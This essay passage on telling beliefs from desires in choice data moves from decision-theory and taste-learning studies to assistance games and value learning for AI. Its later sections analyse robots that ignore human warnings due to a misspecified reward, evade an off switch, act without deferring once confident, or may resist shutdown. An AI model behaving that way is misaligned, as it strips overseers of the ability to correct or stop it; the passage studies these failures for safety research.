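Suppose she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. Her credence in his recovery must be 0.9 if a dollar is worth the same to her either way, but 0.75 if a dollar is worth three times as much to her after a recovery. This is the same problem as with Ann and Beth. Paying her for an accurate forecast does not avoid it, because the payment is also worth more to her in one state than in the other.

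Tsakas's solution is to ask her about a *proxy*, a fact that is correlated with her husband's recovery but doesn't matter to her once she knows whether he has recovered. Without knowing it, the husband enters a drug trial in which he has an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. An experimenter offers her some bets that pay only if he got the drug and recovers, and others that pay only if he got the placebo and recovers. Since he is well whenever any of these bets pays, money is worth the same to her in each case, and her choices show her credence that he got the drug, given that he recovers. Similar bets that pay only if he remains paralysed show her credence that he got the drug, given that he doesn't recover.

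In Tsakas's example these credences are 0.80 and 0.40. Her overall credence that he got the drug is 0.50, so if x is her credence that he will recover,

0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50,

and x is 0.25. It follows that she gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to his receiving the placebo and recovering. Dividing by 0.50, the probability of the placebo, gives 0.10 as her credence that he will recover if he got the placebo. A placebo leaves his prospects as they were, so 0.10 is also her credence in his recovery without any trial.

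The method assumes that once she knows the outcome, she does not care which treatment he had, which would be false if the drug had lasting side effects. It also assumes that she thinks a placebo changes nothing and that she accepts the announced odds of 50%. Tsakas acknowledges that choices cannot test any of these assumptions. Choices can test the remaining condition, which in this example is that her credence that he had the drug must be different given recovery than given paralysis. If both credences were 0.50, every value of x would solve the equation.

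The method is appealing because the experimenter can look for a proxy that makes the assumptions plausible. Someone worried about placebo effects could use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery but nothing else. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the quantity of interest with a more defensible one about something else. Lu and Tsakas both infer a joint probability for the state and a second variable. Lu gets the overall frequency of that variable, the signal, from repeated choices, while Tsakas gets it from the announced odds. The wife has to be right about a random assignment, which is much easier to guarantee than being right about the weather or the quality of job applicants.

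Tsakas's method also does without the evidence test. The wife can place all her bets on the same day, and the calculation doesn't require her utilities to stay fixed when news arrives, so the method can be used to check the test. An experimenter who knows her credences can use her other bets to work out how much more a dollar is worth to her if her husband recovers than if he doesn't. The experimenter could find this ratio before and after some medical news. If the news changed her credence but not the ratio, her behavior would fit the test. A change in the ratio would mean that her utilities had changed.

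Even then, her choices between bets would reveal what money is worth to her in each state, but not how much she wants him to recover. No bet affects whether he recovers, so adding 1,000 to her utility for every outcome in which he does would not change any of those choices.

### How people read beliefs and desires from movement

People attribute beliefs and desires to each other on much less evidence. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed viewers short animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spots on campus, so at most two can come on any day. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot as he leaves his office. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot,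 then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appeared.

Sixteen participants watched animations of this kind and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with a model that treats the student as an approximately rational planner. The model first assigns roughly equal probabilities to many combinations of initial beliefs and desires. It then calculates how likely each combination makes the observed path and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew which food the student preferred and had to work out from his path where three food carts stood.

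Baker and colleagues also tested simpler models. In one, the student already knows where everything is. In another, walking takes him no effort. A third uses only cues from his movements, such as whether he heads towards a truck. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements, across 73 animations in the first experiment and 19 paths in the second.

| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Locations of carts |
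|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Only the full model does well in every column. Movement cues predict judgements about beliefs almost as well, but they do worst on desires, and Baker and colleagues had to fit them separately to each experiment.

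These correlations measure agreement with the viewers. The animated student has no real beliefs for the viewers or the model to get right. The experiments show how people choose among decompositions, and the model's success suggests that they rely on assumptions that would exclude most of Ann's rivals. These assumptions are that the student gets the same utility from a truck wherever it stands, that he sees whatever is in his line of sight, and that his desires stay constant throughout an episode while his beliefs may change as he walks.

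The assumption of constant desires rules out another explanation of his walk. Without any false belief or missing truck, the student might have liked Lebanese food best, correctly expected the Lebanese truck behind the building, and stopped wanting Lebanese food when he saw the truck. The model excludes this explanation because it has the evidence test built in, so what he sees can change his beliefs but not his desires. That assumption is sensible for a one-minute walk to lunch, but people's tastes in food do change over months or years.

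### Discovering a taste or changing it

Some of those changes are discoveries. A person who has never tried kombucha may have a fixed taste for it that she doesn't yet know about. Two customers at a café show how discovering a taste differs from acquiring one. Each currently values tea at 5.5 and kombucha at 5. Tonight each will get a free sample of kombucha, whatever she orders today. Hana expects that afterwards she will value kombucha at either 8 or 2, with equal odds. Iris expects to value it at either 8 or 6.

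If someone is learning about a fixed taste, her current value for something equals the average of the values she expects to have later, weighted by their odds. This is the martingale property applied to utility. Hana may be learning in this way, since her current value is 5, the average of 8 and 2. Iris's current value is also 5, but she expects it to become 8 or 6, and the average of those is at least 6 whatever odds she gives them. If 5 were her estimate of a fixed taste, she would already have raised it, so she must expect her taste itself to change.

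Both women order tea today, but their choices differ if the café also asks them to order now for tomorrow. Hana orders tea again, because kombucha is still worth only 5 to her on average. Iris orders kombucha for tomorrow. If Hana can leave tomorrow's order open, she will, because she expects to get 8 from kombucha half the time and can otherwise order tea, which is worth 5.5, for an average of 6.75.

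Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) give a general theory of such cases in *Dynamic Random Utility*. In their model of *evolving utility*, an agent's tastes may change randomly from one period to the next, and she correctly anticipates the possible changes. Learning about a fixed but unknown taste is a special case, in which her utility at each time is the expected value of that taste given what she knows. An observer who sees only one period of choices cannot distinguish the special case from the general model. Frick and colleagues ask what more the observer can learn from the repeated choices of a large population.

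Even the general model of evolving tastes rules out some patterns of choice. Suppose a shop adds a third brand that attracts only customers who would otherwise have bought brand Y. The same people still buy brand X, so their later choices should be the same as they would have been without the third brand. If merely seeing it changed what they chose the following week, the model could not explain the change.

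Learning also requires what Frick and colleagues call *consumption inertia*. If people chose tea today when kombucha was available, some of them must choose tea again tomorrow when those are the only two options. In a crowd of Hanas, half would choose tea again, while in a crowd of Irises with accurate expectations, everyone would switch to kombucha. For simple problems in which today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options, Frick and colleagues prove that an agent with evolving utility fits the learning model exactly when her choices show this inertia, provided there is a pair of options she always ranks the same way.

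The restriction to two options is necessary. Someone who doesn't know whether she loves kombucha and hates coffee, or the reverse, might sensibly order tea from a menu with all three. Once she finds out, she would never order tea from that menu, although all she did was learn.

Inertia is easy to confuse with *consumption persistence*, a common pattern in studies of brand loyalty in which people who bought something last time are more likely to buy it now than people who bought something else. Frick and colleagues show that persistence corresponds to a kind of stability in tastes, and that neither persistence nor learning implies the other. Suppose 40% of yesterday's tea drinkers order tea today, compared with 50% of yesterday's kombucha drinkers. Persistence fails, but both groups might be learning about tastes that haven't changed. The tea drinkers, for example, might have preferred tea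 by 0.5 on average yesterday, with a 40% chance of finding that they preferred it by 2.75 and a 60% chance of finding that they preferred kombucha by 1.

Inertia is also a rather weak test of learning. If 99 out of 100 tea drinkers switch to kombucha after a sample, an observer can still call them learners by supposing that each had a 99% chance of liking it slightly more than tea and a 1% chance of loathing it. If the 99 prefer kombucha by 1 and the other prefers tea by 149, they prefer tea by 0.5 on average. Their choices after the sample do not show how strongly that one person dislikes kombucha compared with how strongly the others like it, much as choices about umbrellas do not show how Beth's stakes in rain compare with her stakes in dry weather.

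Orders placed in advance reveal more, because the customer weighs the possibilities herself. She will order tea for tomorrow if she really has a 1% chance of a severe dislike, but kombucha if the dislike would be mild. When an agent's choices can affect her later options, Frick and colleagues characterize learning with a stronger axiom, *consumption stationarity*, which reflects the martingale property. A learner who must choose before new information arrives has no reason to rank options differently for tomorrow than for today.

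Advance orders also help when people's expectations are wrong. Suppose everyone who tries kombucha likes it, but newcomers expect not to. They will all switch after the sample and violate inertia, though their tastes stayed the same and only their beliefs were mistaken. As with Gil's hiring, the switch looks like a fact about desire because the observer assumed accurate beliefs. The newcomers order tea for both days in advance, which distinguishes them from Iris. But people who are about to acquire a taste for kombucha without knowing it would place the same orders as the mistaken newcomers, both before and after the sample, so their orders can't distinguish the two groups.

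### Where the martingale test stops

Failing the martingale test is evidence of a change in taste, at least when the person's own expectations fail it, but passing is not evidence that the taste is fixed. A third customer, Jo, has taste buds that change a little every night, so that her value for kombucha rises or falls by 3 with equal odds. It starts at 5, goes to 8 or 2 after the first night, and is 11, 5 or −1 after the second. Jo knows all this. On the first day there is nothing about her taste for her to discover, because her taste buds have not yet changed.

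An observer can still describe Jo as learning about a fixed taste for kombucha. On this description, her taste is 11 with probability 1/4, 5 with probability 1/2 and −1 with probability 1/4. The average is 5, which is her value on the first day. If her value rises to 8 on the second day, the observer says that she has received good news and that only 11 and 5 remain possible, with equal odds and an average of 8. If it falls to 2, only 5 and −1 remain possible, with equal odds and an average of 2. The description predicts every order she places, including those she places in advance.

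We can do the same for anyone whose tastes have the martingale property over a finite number of periods. Let u₀, u₁, ..., u_T be her utilities for some option from the first period to the last. If each utility is the average of the possible next ones, then by repeated averaging u_t equals the expected value of u_T given what she knows at time t. If we call u_T her true taste, every earlier utility is an estimate of it. Frick and colleagues' definition of learning permits this because it requires only that there be some fixed utility for the agent to estimate. They prove in their appendix that, for any finite number of periods, an agent's choices fit the learning model if and only if they fit a model in which each period's utility is the average of the next period's, up to a choice of scale.

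It is somewhat artificial to say that Jo's taste on the first day was "really" what it became on the third. A physiologist who measured her taste buds each morning would have good grounds to reject that claim, but the observer sees only what she orders and has no such measurements.

### Tastes that people learn by consuming

In these examples, the customers got the kombucha sample whatever they ordered. More often, people find out whether they like something by choosing it. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) models an agent who starts with a set of utility functions that might be hers and a credence in each. When she consumes something, she learns its utility, rules out the functions that gave it a different utility, and updates her credences in the rest by conditionalization. The observer sees her preferences between pairs, each made up of something to consume today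 and a menu to choose from tomorrow.

In Cooke's example, Alice can travel to work by bus, which she knows well, or by Uber, which has just come to her city. If she takes the bus today, she learns nothing and may as well commit to it for tomorrow by buying a monthly pass. If she takes an Uber, she may want to keep tomorrow's choice open in case she likes it. A ride with Lyft, Uber's competitor, can have the same effect if she thinks she is likely to feel similarly about the two services.

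Learning can also reverse Alice's choice for today. Suppose the bus is worth 6 to her, and an Uber is worth either 9 or 1, with equal odds. If she will be walking to a new job tomorrow, she takes the bus today, since 6 is more than the Uber's average of 5. If she will face the same choice again tomorrow, taking the bus both days gives her 12. Taking an Uber today gives her 5 on average. Tomorrow she will take another Uber for 9 if she liked the first, or the bus for 6 if she didn't, which averages 7.5. The total is 12.5, so she tries the Uber. An observer who ignored tomorrow would think her preference between bus and Uber had changed. Cooke calls this behaviour *experimentation* and shows that it can partially identify what she is uncertain about, even when the observer never sees her choose a menu.

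This inference depends on a restriction in Cooke's model. The value Alice puts on being committed to an Uber tomorrow must be the same whatever she takes today, because a ride can give her information but cannot make her like Ubers more on average. A second person, Kit, values the bus at 6 and an Uber at 5, but knows that one ride would accustom her to Ubers and raise their value to 8. Like Alice, she takes the bus when she will be walking tomorrow and the Uber when she will face the choice again. Two Uber rides are worth 13 to her, and two bus rides are worth 12. Kit therefore makes the same choices as Alice, but she takes the Uber to acquire a taste for Ubers rather than to get information.

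Kit and Alice differ in their attitudes to commitment. If Kit takes an Uber today, her total is 13 whether or not she agrees to take one tomorrow as well. The same agreement would cut Alice's total from 12.5 to 10. Kit also violates Cooke's restriction, since being committed to an Uber tomorrow is worth 8 to her if she takes one today and 5 if she doesn't. Researchers who study machines that learn their rewards use a similar condition, called unriggability, to rule out agents that steer what they learn.

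A record of rides alone would be much less informative. Frick and colleagues note that past consumption can affect later choices through habit as well as through learning. Following the economist James Heckman, they also warn that earlier rides may have had no effect on later ones. People who took Ubers last month may take more of them this month simply because they liked them all along.

Even Alice's attitude to commitment cannot show that her taste existed before the ride. Suppose that a first ride changes how much she enjoys Ubers, raising the value from 5 to 9 or lowering it to 1 with equal odds. She would then make every choice in the example just as she would if the ride only revealed her taste. She would try an Uber when she expected to face the choice again, refuse to commit in advance, and value a committed ride tomorrow at 5 whatever she did today.

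## Assistance-game agents and their changing reward estimates

Some robots are easier to classify than people like Alice, because their designers build a fixed goal into the model and leave the robot to find out what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. In this game, a human and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it.

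Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from a person's behaviour what reward she is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that a robot that simply adopted the inferred reward would come to want coffee itself after watching people make it every morning. Their robot instead has a single fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, and gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. The designer of the household robot that switched from coffee to tea described it the same way.

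### The parts of the game

The reward is a function R(s, a; θ), where s is the state of the world, a is the pair of actions that the human and the robot take, and θ is the *reward parameter*, which determines the human's reward function. Both players know the form of R. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. In each round, both players observe the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did.

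The human's actions are the robot's evidence about θ. If a human with parameter θ would take action a_H in state s with probability π(a_H | s, θ), then the robot's credences after seeing that action are

P(θ | s, a_H) ∝ π(a_H | s, θ) P(θ).

This is conditionalization, with the human's policy supplying the likelihoods.

Planning for two players with different information is normally very hard. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it reduces to a problem for a single agent in a partly hidden world, where the hidden state is the pair of the world's state and θ. A robot that doesn't know whether its owner likes tea is in the same formal position as one that doesn't know what is behind a door. There is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the visible state and the robot's current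 credences about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those credences.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the stability of θ into the rule for how the hidden state changes. If x is the visible state, and the human's choice depends only on what has happened so far and on θ, the probability of moving from (x, θ) to (x', θ') while the human does a_H is

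T(x, a_H, a_R, x') × 1(θ' = θ) × P(a_H | x, a_R, θ).

T gives the ordinary effects of the two actions. The middle factor is 1 if θ stays the same and 0 if it changes, so θ stays fixed. If the robot later behaves differently in the same visible state, its credences about θ must have changed.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot making office supplies. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot begins with a uniform prior over θ, so its mean estimate is 0.5.

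Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot can work out the value of each batch from the mean of θ alone. Suppose the human is an "expert", meaning that she makes whatever is worth most to her on her own turn. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. When the robot sees two paperclips, it rules out the lower half of the range. Its credences are now uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75.

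| Robot's batch | Expected value before | Expected value after two paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 paperclips | 45 | 67.5 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 staples | 45 | 22.5 |

Without a demonstration, the robot would have made 50 of each. After it, the robot makes 90 paperclips.

### Two answers from one test

A bystander who doesn't know about θ might describe the robot by its *expected reward function*, which gives each batch its average value, weighted by the robot's credences. This function is 0.5p + 0.5q before the demonstration and 0.75p + 0.25q afterwards. The robot used to trade paperclips for staples one for one and now wants three staples for each paperclip, though it was always certain how many of each it would produce. If outcomes are batches of office supplies, then evidence has changed the robot's utilities, and what looks like its goal counts as a belief under the evidence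 test.

The designer describes each outcome more fully, as a batch together with a value of θ. Ninety paperclips are worth 90 if θ is 1, 45 if θ is 0.5 and nothing if θ is 0. The demonstration changes the robot's credences but not these values, so the robot passes the test in the ordinary way.

The arithmetic of derived desires supports the designer's description. Before the human acted, the robot valued making 90 paperclips, on the condition that she made two, at 67.5, and it gave making them the same value after she did. The martingale property also holds, because the robot expected its mean for θ to move to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal odds, and those average to 0.5, its mean before she acted.

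The bystander hasn't yet seen how the robot values the demonstration itself, but this defence predicts it. The robot expects 50 if it acts at once, but if it watches first, it expects 67.5 whichever item the human makes. It should therefore be willing to give up anything less than 17.5 to watch.

By contrast, a robot we can call the copier really does change its goal. It now values paperclips and staples equally for their own sake, but whatever it sees a person make becomes three times as valuable to it as the other item. Without a demonstration, it makes 50 of each. After seeing a person make two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. By its present values, those 90 are worth only 45, while the mixed batch is worth 50, so it would give up as much as 5 units of value to avoid seeing the demonstration. The two robots behave identically before and after a demonstration, but they differ over whether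 to see one. Advance orders distinguished Hana from Iris in the same way.

### Can every change of goal become a belief?

Daniel Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a more general agent, the *value learner*. It can learn and maximize any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers give it an account of what counts as evidence about that function. We can write the aim of such an agent as

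V(h) = Σ P(u | h) u(h),

where h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and the sum runs over the candidate utility functions u. The agent may favour one candidate in the morning and another in the evening, but V never changes.

The main objection to the designer's defence comes from that generality. Suppose a machine is wired to make paperclips when its lamp is red and staples when the lamp is green. The obvious description is that its goal changes with the lamp, but we could equally say that its goal has always been to make the right supplies and that it treats a red lamp as conclusive evidence that paperclips are right. Setting P(u | h) to 1 for the paperclip utility whenever the lamp is red gives the machine a fixed higher-level utility and a belief that responds to evidence.

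The trick works even for the copier if utilities can attach to complete histories that include the agent's own actions. We can assign 1 to every history in which the copier does what it actually does, including looking away, and 0 to all the others. The copier then maximizes a fixed utility. Any behaviour passes the evidence test if utilities are assigned this way, so passing is no evidence of belief. The reply about the conditioned dog had the same fault.

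The defence can work if it claims more than that a fixed utility exists. In the assistance game, θ matters outside the robot. It determines how satisfied the human will be with 90 paperclips and explains why she made two. A colleague could learn about it by asking her. In the lamp machine's case, nothing depends on the "right supplies" except what the machine does.

The two machines therefore respond differently to further information. Suppose the robot learns that the human had run out of wire for staples. She would then have made two paperclips whatever θ was, so her action is equally likely under every θ and provides no evidence about it. The robot's mean returns to 0.5 and it goes back to making 50 of each. Learning why the lamp is red makes no difference to the lamp machine, because its state responds to the red light as a stimulus and not as evidence of anything that could be otherwise.

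So the designer is entitled to say that only a credence changed, because θ is connected to the human and the robot's own actions do not set it. The formula for the posterior does not guarantee either condition. A bystander who saw only the finished batches would have no reason to accept the designer's account over the one for the lamp machine.

### The same action under different models of the human

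The missing wire also shows how much the robot's inference depends on an assumption about why people act. The robot never observes θ, so it uses a model of the human to get credences about θ from the human's action.

In their example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a human who makes one of each item whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. If she makes two paperclips, it can infer that θ is above 2/3, with a mean of 5/6. They also consider a human who thinks about what the robot will learn from her. If she makes two staples and the robot then makes 90, the 92 staples are worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the 51 of each are worth 51. She should therefore make two staples only if θ is below 41/92 and, by symmetry, two paperclips only if it is above 51/92.

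This kind of teaching benefits a human whose θ is 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, when it could have made a mixed batch worth 50. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

| Why the robot thinks she made two paperclips | Mean of θ afterwards | Expected value of 90 paperclips |
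|---|---|---|
| She had no wire for staples | 0.5 | 45 |
| She makes what is worth most on her own turn | 0.75 | 67.5 |
| She is teaching the robot | about 0.78 | about 69.9 |
| She makes one of each unless θ is in an outer third | about 0.83 | 75 |

The prior, the reward function and the observed action are the same in every row. The evidence test is whether a state responds to evidence, but to apply it here, we first need a human model to determine what the evidence supports.

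A bad model can leave a person with no way to make herself understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a human and a robot build a shape out of blocks. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the human works as if she were alone and picks at random among equally good moves. A block at the side is then certain if she wants A and has a probability of 1/2 if she wants B. If the robot's credence in A was b, it becomes

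2b / (1 + b).

When b is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot builds B. It also builds B if she puts a block on top instead. Whenever b starts below 1/3, a person who wants A cannot stop the robot from building B in this exchange. Assuming a more rational human does not help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes a bad move. A robot that expects her to choose moves for what they convey can exceed this limit, because it treats two moves that are equally good for the task as different signals.

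The set of possible values for θ can also be too small. In the office-supplies game, every θ makes some batch worth producing. If the human would rather keep the wire for a fence, no value of θ represents what she wants, and no demonstration will persuade the robot to leave the wire alone. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot will refuse even the first order it receives if no θ it considers would make that order the best one. It also shows that wrong models of people's preferences or behaviour can make the robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be.

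### Mistakes that evidence cannot correct

The designer's defence relies on R staying fixed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when the fixed R contains a mistake. In its example, θ is either 0 or 1, with equal odds. A safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ and recommends an action. But in one robot out of ten, a programmer got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

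The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action no matter what the human recommends. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value for the human whatever she does.

Her warnings don't change the robot's credences because it interprets them with the same faulty function, R. It calculates that a sensible human would recommend the risky action whether θ was 0 or 1. It therefore treats a recommendation to play safe as a slip, equally likely on both hypotheses, and its credence in θ = 1 stays at 0.5. The robot conditionalizes correctly, and its model of how often people slip may be accurate. The mistake is in R, which the robot has no credences about. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

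Adding an off switch that the robot may choose to obey doesn't change the result. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that ignores her. She then gets 1 from nine robots in ten and 0 from the tenth, an average of 0.9. But the average turns negative again if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the place where the switch works.

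Even a robot with the correct R has less reason to obey as it learns more. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse a game in which a robot can carry out a plan at once, leave the decision to the human or do nothing. Suppose a plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the human, and p is the robot's credence that it is worth 10. Acting at once has an expected value of 20p − 10. If the human always judges correctly, leaving the decision to her has an expected value of 10p, which is never less than that of acting at once. If she misjudges one plan in ten, the expected value of leaving it to her falls to 10p − 1, and the robot does better by acting alone once p is above 0.9.

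At a credence of 0.5, the robot asks, because asking is worth 4 and acting is worth 0. At 0.95, asking is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it acts without asking. If it asked and she said no, its credence would fall only to about 0.68, and it would still estimate the plan's value at about 3.6. Critics of assistance games call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A robot defers because the human knows something that it doesn't, and it loses that reason as it learns. A robot that foresees this may resist being switched off now, since it expects to serve θ better later than the human could without it.

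Defenders reply that if the robot's 0.95 is accurate, it is right more often than she is, and overruling her serves her best. If the 0.95 is not accurate, the fault lies in the prior or the human model, not in learning. The argument about deference then becomes an argument about misspecification. That seems correct, but it gives little comfort, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers got something wrong without noticing. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game robot will shut down on request under four conditions: it has learned the human's private information, it has seen whatever else she saw, it is able to shut down, and she never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed, which rules out the one mistake in ten.

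Wei Dai worried that calling something a belief would open it to correction. In an assistance game, the robot's estimate of θ is a belief, but it can be corrected only by evidence that counts under R, the prior and the human model.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

In the standard game the human knows θ from the start, but a person who has never tried kombucha may not know whether she likes it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning her own tastes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose random payouts have different averages. In the assistive version, the human requests an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human experiences the reward. The robot sees her requests but not the rewards. The parameter θ, which sets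 the payouts, is fixed, but neither of them knows it.

Chan and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost by not always pulling the best arm. Helping a person who knows what she likes is easy even if she makes mistakes, because the robot can pull whichever arm she has requested most often. Suppose one arm pays 0.9 on average and another 0.5, and she requests the better one 80% of the time. Their formula then puts the team's expected regret at no more than

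(0.9 − 0.5) / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 2,

however long they play.

The same robot can fail badly with a person who is learning. Suppose a familiar arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one gives 1 four times in five and nothing otherwise. A person who always requests the arm that has done best so far tries the unfamiliar one, gets nothing and goes back to the familiar one. The robot treats her requests as signs of a settled preference and pulls the familiar arm too. She may never see the better arm's reward again, and so lose an average of 0.3 a round. Chan and colleagues prove that this pairing can get stuck permanently. A robot that models her as a learner can avoid this by pulling each arm from time to time, so that her estimates improve, and then following her requests.

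A person who learns less well can be easier for a robot to help. One example is someone who repeats her last choice of arm if it gave a reward and switches if it didn't. With two arms that give a reward of 1 on 90% and 50% of pulls, and nothing otherwise, she would spend a sixth of her time on the worse arm however long she played alone. But the robot can infer from each of her requests exactly whether the last pull gave a reward. With a suitable robot, the team does as well as the best possible player who sees the rewards directly.

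Under these results, the robot has to estimate both what the human likes and what she currently thinks she likes. When her requests change, the robot attributes the change to her beliefs and treats θ as unchanged. This applies the evidence test to another person, and the model assumes that the attribution is correct, as Lu's theorem assumed that signals don't change tastes. Kit violates the assumption, because her first ride would make her like Ubers more. A robot that kept giving her rides to inform her would be changing the preferences it was trying to learn.

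### A goal with 10^400 possible values

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Here θ is the complete plan of the house the human wants to build, in a space 11 blocks by 10 by 10 with ten block types. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1, and each incorrect one loses 1.

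With the assistant's help, a simulated human took 158 building actions instead of 200 on houses the assistant had not seen in training. The assistant did about 27% of the building, and the share of the house completed rose from about 71% to 80%. In a study with real players, the assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions they took, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

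In one episode the assistant built the walls too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the rest. On the designers' account, the assistant wanted throughout to build the house the player had planned, and the broken block was evidence about that plan. Someone watching would say instead that the assistant had first wanted the extra blocks there and then wanted them gone.

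The belief is harder to point to here than in the paperclip game, because no computer could store a separate credence for each of 10^400 plans. The assistant has a neural network that takes in what has happened and predicts, among other things, rewards and the human's next actions. The division into a credence about θ and a fixed R comes from the training set-up, in which a program picked a plan, hid it from the assistant and scored both players by it. An engineer who found the trained network with no record of its training would need experiments to show that its predicted rewards were estimates of something.

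The assistant also depends on its model of the human, which Laidlaw and colleagues treat as one of the two main obstacles to using assistance games. The most helpful assistants came from human models that combine imitation of people's play with planning.

### When θ changes, and when there is no single θ

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that θ stays the same. The game has T rounds, and the human has a separate preference θ⁽ᵗ⁾ in each. She sees θ⁽ᵗ⁾ and acts, then the assistant sees her action and responds. Both receive the same reward, which depends on their two actions and θ⁽ᵗ⁾. The preference can change between rounds without anyone having learned anything, as when a person wants coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday.

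In this game, the human's preference can change, which is a real change of goal, while the assistant's beliefs change too. The assistant's objective, the shared reward, stays the same. But the assistant may learn without forming a credence about θ⁽ᵗ⁾. Its policy is a rule for responding to each human action, such as fetching milk when she fills the kettle, and it can improve the rule by noticing which responses earn reward. The rule responds to evidence, as the test says a belief should, but it also directs action, as a desire is supposed to.

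Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning methods for both players that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players share a random code in advance. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 100. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction. The guarantees hold only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If later preferences can depend on what the players have done, there are basic limits on what any assistant can learn to do.

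A person may also have no complete ranking for the robot to discover. Benavoli and colleagues model a human who judges options by several utilities at once. In one of their examples, option X scores 9.1 and 8.9 on two utilities, and option Y scores 9.5 and 3.1. Neither is better on both, so she has no preference between them. If forced to choose, she may pick X today and Y tomorrow. A robot that assumes a single utility will mistake this for error and lower its estimate of her reliability. In the off-switch game, a lower estimate makes the robot less willing to leave decisions to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore have the robot learn several utilities and let the human answer that she cannot choose.

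Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects to the whole approach. Spizzirri argues that assuming a person's values form a utility function with unknown parameters already takes a position on what values are, and that behaviour can only fill in the parameters. Spizzirri agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view, learning several utilities only postpones the difficulty, because the robot must eventually do one thing, and asking the human every time is impractical. Berlin's thesis is controversial, and a robot that asks only about real conflicts might not have to ask very often. But the designer's defence does depend on the assumption that some value of θ is the human's, since otherwise a credence about θ could not be true or false.

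θ may be ambiguous even when a person's ranking is complete and stable. Benavoli and colleagues do not assume that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world, and their robot learns a single value for each act without separating the human's beliefs from her tastes. Suppose the robot is helping either Ann or Beth, who make identical choices about umbrellas, and its forecast, which is better than hers, puts the chance of rain at 0.3. Leaving the umbrella is worth 1.4 under either woman's utilities, but taking it is worth 1.9 under Ann's and 1.1 under Beth's, so the robot should hand it to Ann but not to Beth.

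## When a learned reward is a fact and when the agent shapes it

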